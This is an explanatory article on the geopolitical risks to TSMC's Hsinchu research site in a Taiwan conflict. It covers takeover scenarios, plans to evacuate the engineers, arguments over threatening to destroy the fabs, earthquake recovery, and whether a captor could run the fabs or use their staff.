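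A rule about which node an overseas fab may run doesn't directly determine where TSMC does its research. In March 2025, TSMC announced an expansion that included a research centre in Arizona, but the announcement didn't specify a node for the centre. If the centre's engineers improve processes that the Arizona fabs already run, they will be doing what TSMC calls fab-level research. To develop a new node there, TSMC would also need a development line for trial wafers and enough experienced researchers to run it, and most of those researchers work in Hsinchu.

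## What a war over Taiwan could mean for the site and its engineers

TSMC could lose much of its ability to develop new nodes if a war over Taiwan reached Hsinchu, because most of its process researchers are there. China regards Taiwan as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. Discussions of what a war would mean for TSMC often treat three different events as one: China could capture the fabs and their staff, the United States could evacuate the engineers, or someone could make the fabs unusable. After an evacuation, China might hold working fabs but have too few people able to run them. Demolishing the fabs would destroy the machines, but the engineers would still be in Taiwan.

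Nearly all writing about these scenarios is about TSMC as a whole or Taiwan's entire chip industry, so conclusions about Hsinchu are mostly inferences from what TSMC does there.

### Capture by force or by purchase

Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in August 2022 that a military takeover would leave the company's factory "not operable". China might therefore try to gain control without fighting near the fabs. *Silicon Hegemon* (Collins and Erickson, 2023) describes a hypothetical attempt in August 2027. In this scenario, after three months of live-fire exercises around Taiwan, many ships and most air cargo services avoid the island, and TSMC's market value has fallen from US$700 billion to US$300 billion. China's state chip fund and SMIC offer to buy 51% of the company, and Beijing promises safe passage for ships and aircraft once the sale is complete.

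Collins and Erickson think a Chinese takeover of TSMC is unlikely but would be very damaging, because China would get the company with its staff and suppliers still in place. They suggest giving Taiwan's government a "golden share" that would let it veto any takeover.

In April 2021, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, ran a virtual strategy game about coercion short of war, which it describes in *When the Chips Are Down* (2022). Thirty people from government, industry and civil society formed teams for the United States, China and Taiwan. The scenario began in January 2025, when corrupted code stopped three TSMC factories for two months and nobody knew whether a cyberattack was to blame. The teams then made four moves, each covering a year, and CNAS staff used a simple model of the chip industry to decide the results.

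Hsinchu appears in the game's documentation only in an example of a move the Chinese team could make, a cyber operation to stop TSMC's plant in Hsinchu Science Park from making 2nm chips.

Chinese forces seized TSMC's fabs in some sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams act as governments and technology companies racing to build very advanced AI. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) reviewed 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024 in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*. In about a third of the most recent games, computing power was the main reason for China's moves against Taiwan, which led to an invasion and the capture of the fabs. American AI companies then fell well behind because they had to rely on chips made elsewhere. China sometimes gained computing power, if it could restart production.

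That proportion is not an estimate of the likelihood of a real invasion. The game is about AI, and computing power helps decide who wins, so the Chinese team has a strong reason to want the fabs. Real Chinese leaders have many other concerns. Most players were young, affluent and highly educated people from Europe and North America. The results come from the reflections of three facilitators who had helped design the game.

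War games are better at revealing moves and disagreements that planners may have missed than at predicting events. CNAS ran its game only once and described the outcome as one possible future. In the game, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Chip Production Disrupted For Two Months In Imaginary Simulation Studying Competition*, the American team failed to agree with Taiwan on leading-edge fabs abroad, and relations suffered. In reality, TSMC is expanding in Arizona, though its newest processes still start in Taiwan.

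Some China specialists doubt that chips would greatly affect a decision to invade. Bonny Lin of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, told the New York Times that chips wouldn't be among Beijing's top three considerations. An opinion article quoted by Fortune (2023) argued that China wanted Taiwan long before TSMC existed. If they are right, China might capture the fabs in a war it started for other reasons.

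### Evacuating the engineers

Bloomberg reported on 7 October 2022 that, after Russia invaded Ukraine, US officials had stepped up contingency planning for a Chinese attack on Taiwan and would consider evacuating TSMC's engineers in the worst case. Its follow-up the next week, *No need to blow up TSMC in China war*, described the planning as purely hypothetical. Some former US officials wanted Washington to tell China that the US would destroy the fabs, but there were no current plans to consider this.

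Taiwanese officials responded on 12 October. The defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, told legislators "There is no such plot", according to Chung's *Taiwan denies US has plan to evacuate chip engineers*. The Taipei Times reported that Chiu also told reporters that none of Taiwan's war games had included evacuating TSMC engineers to the United States. The security chief, Chen Ming-tong, was more careful. Taiwan News presented his remarks as a denial, but also reported that he declined to comment on foreign media's views and argued that destroying the plants would be unnecessary.

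These statements are good evidence about Taiwan's exercises in 2022 but weaker evidence about American planning, since the US government could study an evacuation without telling Taiwan's defence ministry.

Taiwan might resist such a plan, as the Taiwanese team did in the CNAS game. The American team wanted to bring semiconductor engineers to safety in the United States, but the Taiwanese team feared a brain drain (Barnes, 2022, *How the computer chip shortage could incite a US conflict with China*). The American team had assumed that Taiwan would go along with its strategy. The game's scenario stopped short of war, so the result doesn't show what Taiwan would do if Chinese troops were already landing.

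Taiwan also has a strategic reason to keep its engineers. Under the "silicon shield" theory, its chip industry protects it because an attack would badly harm the Chinese and American economies. Moving the engineers abroad would weaken this protection. Martijn Rasser, who co-wrote the CNAS study, suggested offering Taiwan stronger security guarantees in exchange for spreading production to other countries. Goldstein (2026) rejects the shield's reasoning from the American side, arguing in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* that protecting TSMC's fabs can't justify going to war with China.

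Outside government, Richards (2025) proposed a detailed evacuation plan in *Saving Taiwan's Silicon Scientists*. The United States would quietly identify the most important engineers, especially in lithography, and agree with Taiwan on voluntary evacuation for them and their families. Allied countries would prepare visas, housing and research sites in advance. Richards had suggested something similar in 2021, and two other writers did so in 2022.

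Richards's model is Operation Paperclip, in which the United States recruited more than 1,600 German scientists, engineers and technicians after the Second World War. Conditions were much easier for Paperclip because Germany had already lost and American troops controlled part of the country. An evacuation from Taiwan would have to happen before or during an attack, possibly under a blockade.

The number of people would also make an evacuation difficult. If each of the research centre's planned staff of more than 7,000 took two relatives, at least 21,000 people would need to leave, enough to fill 70 aircraft with 300 seats each. A smaller group would be easier to move, but someone would have to decide who was indispensable, and a process depends on teams whose members know different steps. In a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, Yadav and Reason considered an evacuation unlikely partly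 because of this difficulty.

Deciding when the engineers should leave may be even harder. If they left at the first sign of danger, development would stop, perhaps for a false alarm, and other Taiwanese might conclude that the government expected to lose. If they waited until they were certain of an attack, the airports might already be closed. Taiwan conscripts men, so many of the engineers are probably reservists whom the army would want to call up.

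Even a successful evacuation would separate the researchers from their machines and trial wafers. TSMC's site in Arizona would be an obvious destination, but 2nm production there is years away. The engineers could help existing fabs immediately, but rebuilding a development line for A14 would take much longer.

Taiwan has held broader exercises in 2026. AsiaOne's *Inside Taiwan's nightmare scenario* (2026) describes one in which more than 370 government and military officials faced a blockade, an earthquake, sabotage and then an invasion. In that sequence, the ordinary routes out of Taiwan could close well before any troops landed. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Taiwan Drills to Test Relocating Arms Production Under Chinese Attack* (2026) reports the defence ministry's announcement that its August drills would test moving weapons production lines and converting civilian factories to military use. The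 plan covered arms production, so it isn't evidence of a plan to defend the science park or move TSMC's staff. The ministers' remarks from 2022 still seem to be the clearest official statements on evacuation.

### Threatening to destroy the fabs

*Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021), an article in the US Army War College journal *Parameters*, makes the best-known argument for threatening to destroy TSMC's fabs. McKinney and Harris think that China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened, and that an American threat of war is dangerous and increasingly hard to believe. They therefore want to deter China by making Taiwan not worth taking.

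TSMC matters to this strategy as a supplier to China. McKinney and Harris note that China made only 6% of the chips it used in 2020. If an invasion led to the destruction of TSMC's fabs, Chinese technology companies would lose their most important supplier during a war, and the damage would last for years. The Communist Party relies on economic growth for its legitimacy, so its leaders might decide that taking Taiwan wasn't worth the economic damage.

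The threat works only if China believes it. Once an invasion had begun, destroying the fabs could no longer prevent it, and Taiwan would lose its most valuable industry even if it won the war. McKinney and Harris acknowledge this problem and suggest that Taiwan's leaders commit themselves publicly, or that an automatic mechanism destroy the fabs once an invasion is confirmed. The mechanism would be more credible, but a false alarm could destroy the fabs in peacetime.

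Their proposal also includes sanctions, armed resistance, refuge abroad for skilled chip workers, and assurances that the United States won't support formal independence for Taiwan. They don't expect any single punishment to be enough.

Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, made a similar point in late 2022. Asia Times reported him as saying that he didn't think the United States would ever let China take the fabs intact. He was more concerned with denying China a monopoly than with deterring an attack.

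The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, published a reply to both, *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive*. It makes three objections. China would want Taiwan even if the island were poor and agrarian, so losing the fabs wouldn't deter it. Talk of destroying them helps Chinese propagandists tell Taiwanese people that the United States treats them as pawns. And the United States could stop the fabs from working simply by cutting off machines, parts and servicing.

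Some evidence supports the objection about propaganda. Chinese state media began discussing an alleged American "plan for the destruction of Taiwan" in February 2023, and China's foreign minister repeated the phrase the next month. This doesn't show how many Taiwanese people the claim persuaded. The first objection also applies to CFR's own alternative. If China would accept almost any economic cost, an embargo wouldn't deter an invasion either, and could only reduce what China gained from one.

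The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* adds a military objection to destroying the fabs, which is that Taiwan's forces need advanced chips for their missiles. Yadav and Reason point out that destroying the fabs might also weaken America's reasons for coming to Taiwan's aid. They think damaging a few essential machines would be a more believable last resort than demolition. Press reports have also described ways to disable some machines remotely. In principle, the owners could later reverse this, so it would harm Taiwan less than demolition.

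### What earthquakes show about physical damage

Fabs could also become unusable even if no one deliberately destroyed them. Taiwan's earthquakes give a rough measure of how sensitive they are. After the magnitude 7.2 earthquake of 3 April 2024, TSMC had more than 70% of its machines working again within 10 hours, and all of them by the end of the third day. Its buildings had no structural damage and its EUV machines survived, but it had to scrap some of the wafers in process. TSMC estimated its loss at about NT$3 billion after insurance. An earthquake in southern Taiwan in January 2025 cost it about NT$5.3 billion.

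Each loss was under 1% of TSMC's revenue for the quarter. But these figures cover the whole company, and the second earthquake was much closer to Tainan than to Hsinchu. The figures probably also understate the harm to research. A trial wafer brings in no revenue, but replacing a scrapped one can take up to three months and delay the next experiment.

TSMC recovered quickly because it still had electricity, staff, spare parts and suppliers who could send help. In a war, it might lose all of these at once. Even without a direct hit, a power cut of several days could ruin wafers and contaminate the cleanrooms, and the engineers might not be able to reach the site to repair the damage.

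### Whether a captured TSMC could produce chips

Chen Ming-tong claimed in October 2022 that China could capture TSMC, the "golden hen", but would get no golden eggs. Chen argued that TSMC couldn't continue production without machines and components from suppliers around the world. The next table lists what a captor would probably have, based on how fabs work.

| What a fab needs | What a captor would probably have |
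|---|---|
| Buildings and machines | Those that survived the fighting |
| Recipes and production data | Most of what TSMC stores in Taiwan |
| Engineers and technicians | Those who hadn't left, willing or not |
| Spare parts and servicing | Parts in stock, but few of the suppliers' specialists |
| Chemicals, gases and blank wafers | Existing stocks, then whatever China could make or buy |
| Electricity | A supply only if the grid worked and fuel shipments resumed |
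| Customers' designs | Designs already in production, but few new ones |

Chen's claim is too strong for the first weeks, when a fab that still had power, staff and materials could finish many of the wafers already on the line. After that, stocks would run down and machines would need parts. The EUV machines come only from the Dutch company ASML, and American companies make other equipment that TSMC can't easily replace. Without these suppliers' help, output at 2nm would probably fall long before all the machines stopped, because yield depends on keeping every machine within narrow limits.

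Older processes, such as Fab 12's 40nm, would be easier to keep running. SMIC already makes much more advanced chips, so Chinese engineers and suppliers could probably support such a line, but China would gain little from it. It would gain more from the 2nm fab and any active development lines in Hsinchu, which are also the parts of the site that depend most on foreign help.

The claim also assumes that other countries would cut TSMC off. Collins and Erickson think that American allies, and powerful interests within the United States, might refuse because their economies need the chips. China could encourage them to refuse by continuing to sell to foreign customers. Western governments avoided strong sanctions on Russian oil for similar reasons, and TSMC is much harder to replace than Russian oil. Yadav and Reason also doubt that governments could keep sanctions in place for long.

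Refusing to supply an occupied TSMC might be easier after a bloody invasion than after a sale that its board had formally accepted, so Chen's claim looks weakest in the case of a forced purchase. Chen is probably right that after an invasion China couldn't keep the leading processes running for long, though this is a judgement about politics as much as engineering. Chen also had a reason to sound confident, because legislators were asking whether the United States might blow up Taiwan's most important company.

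### Putting the engineers to work in China

Even if every fab in Taiwan stopped, China could use TSMC's records and engineers to improve its own fabs over several years. Hsinchu's researchers might be more useful for this than its machines, because they remember which approaches failed.

Some of the engineers' older knowledge could be especially useful to Chinese chipmakers. TSMC made its first 7nm chips without EUV machines, which ASML can't sell to China, so engineers who worked on that process have experience with the kind of older lithography that Chinese chipmakers use. Details that no longer matter to TSMC might still save SMIC months of trial and error. Knowledge of 2nm would be harder to apply, since Chinese fabs would first need suitable machines.

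Richards points to a precedent for taking specialists by force. After the Second World War, the Soviet Union moved thousands of German rocket specialists to its own territory, where they helped Soviet engineers reproduce the V-2 rocket. Coerced experts can therefore be useful, but the V-2 was a finished design, and developing a new chip process would require the engineers to solve problems that nobody had solved before.

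Coerced engineers could refuse to work or, at less risk to themselves, work badly. Collins and Erickson expect that even a little "quiet quitting" could ruin TSMC's output, because forcing people to do something well is harder than stopping them from doing it. By the yield formula, if careless work raised the defect density from 0.1 to 0.2 per square centimetre, the yield of an 8-square-centimetre chip would fall from 45% to 20%. Managers would struggle to prove that anyone was responsible, since defects are common in a new process even when everyone is trying hard.

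Some engineers would cooperate, perhaps for high pay, out of fear for their families or because they wanted to continue their work. Over several years, more of them might adjust to a new employer. China can also recruit without coercion, as SMIC did with Liang Mong-song. A few willing engineers could be more useful to its fabs than many working under threat.
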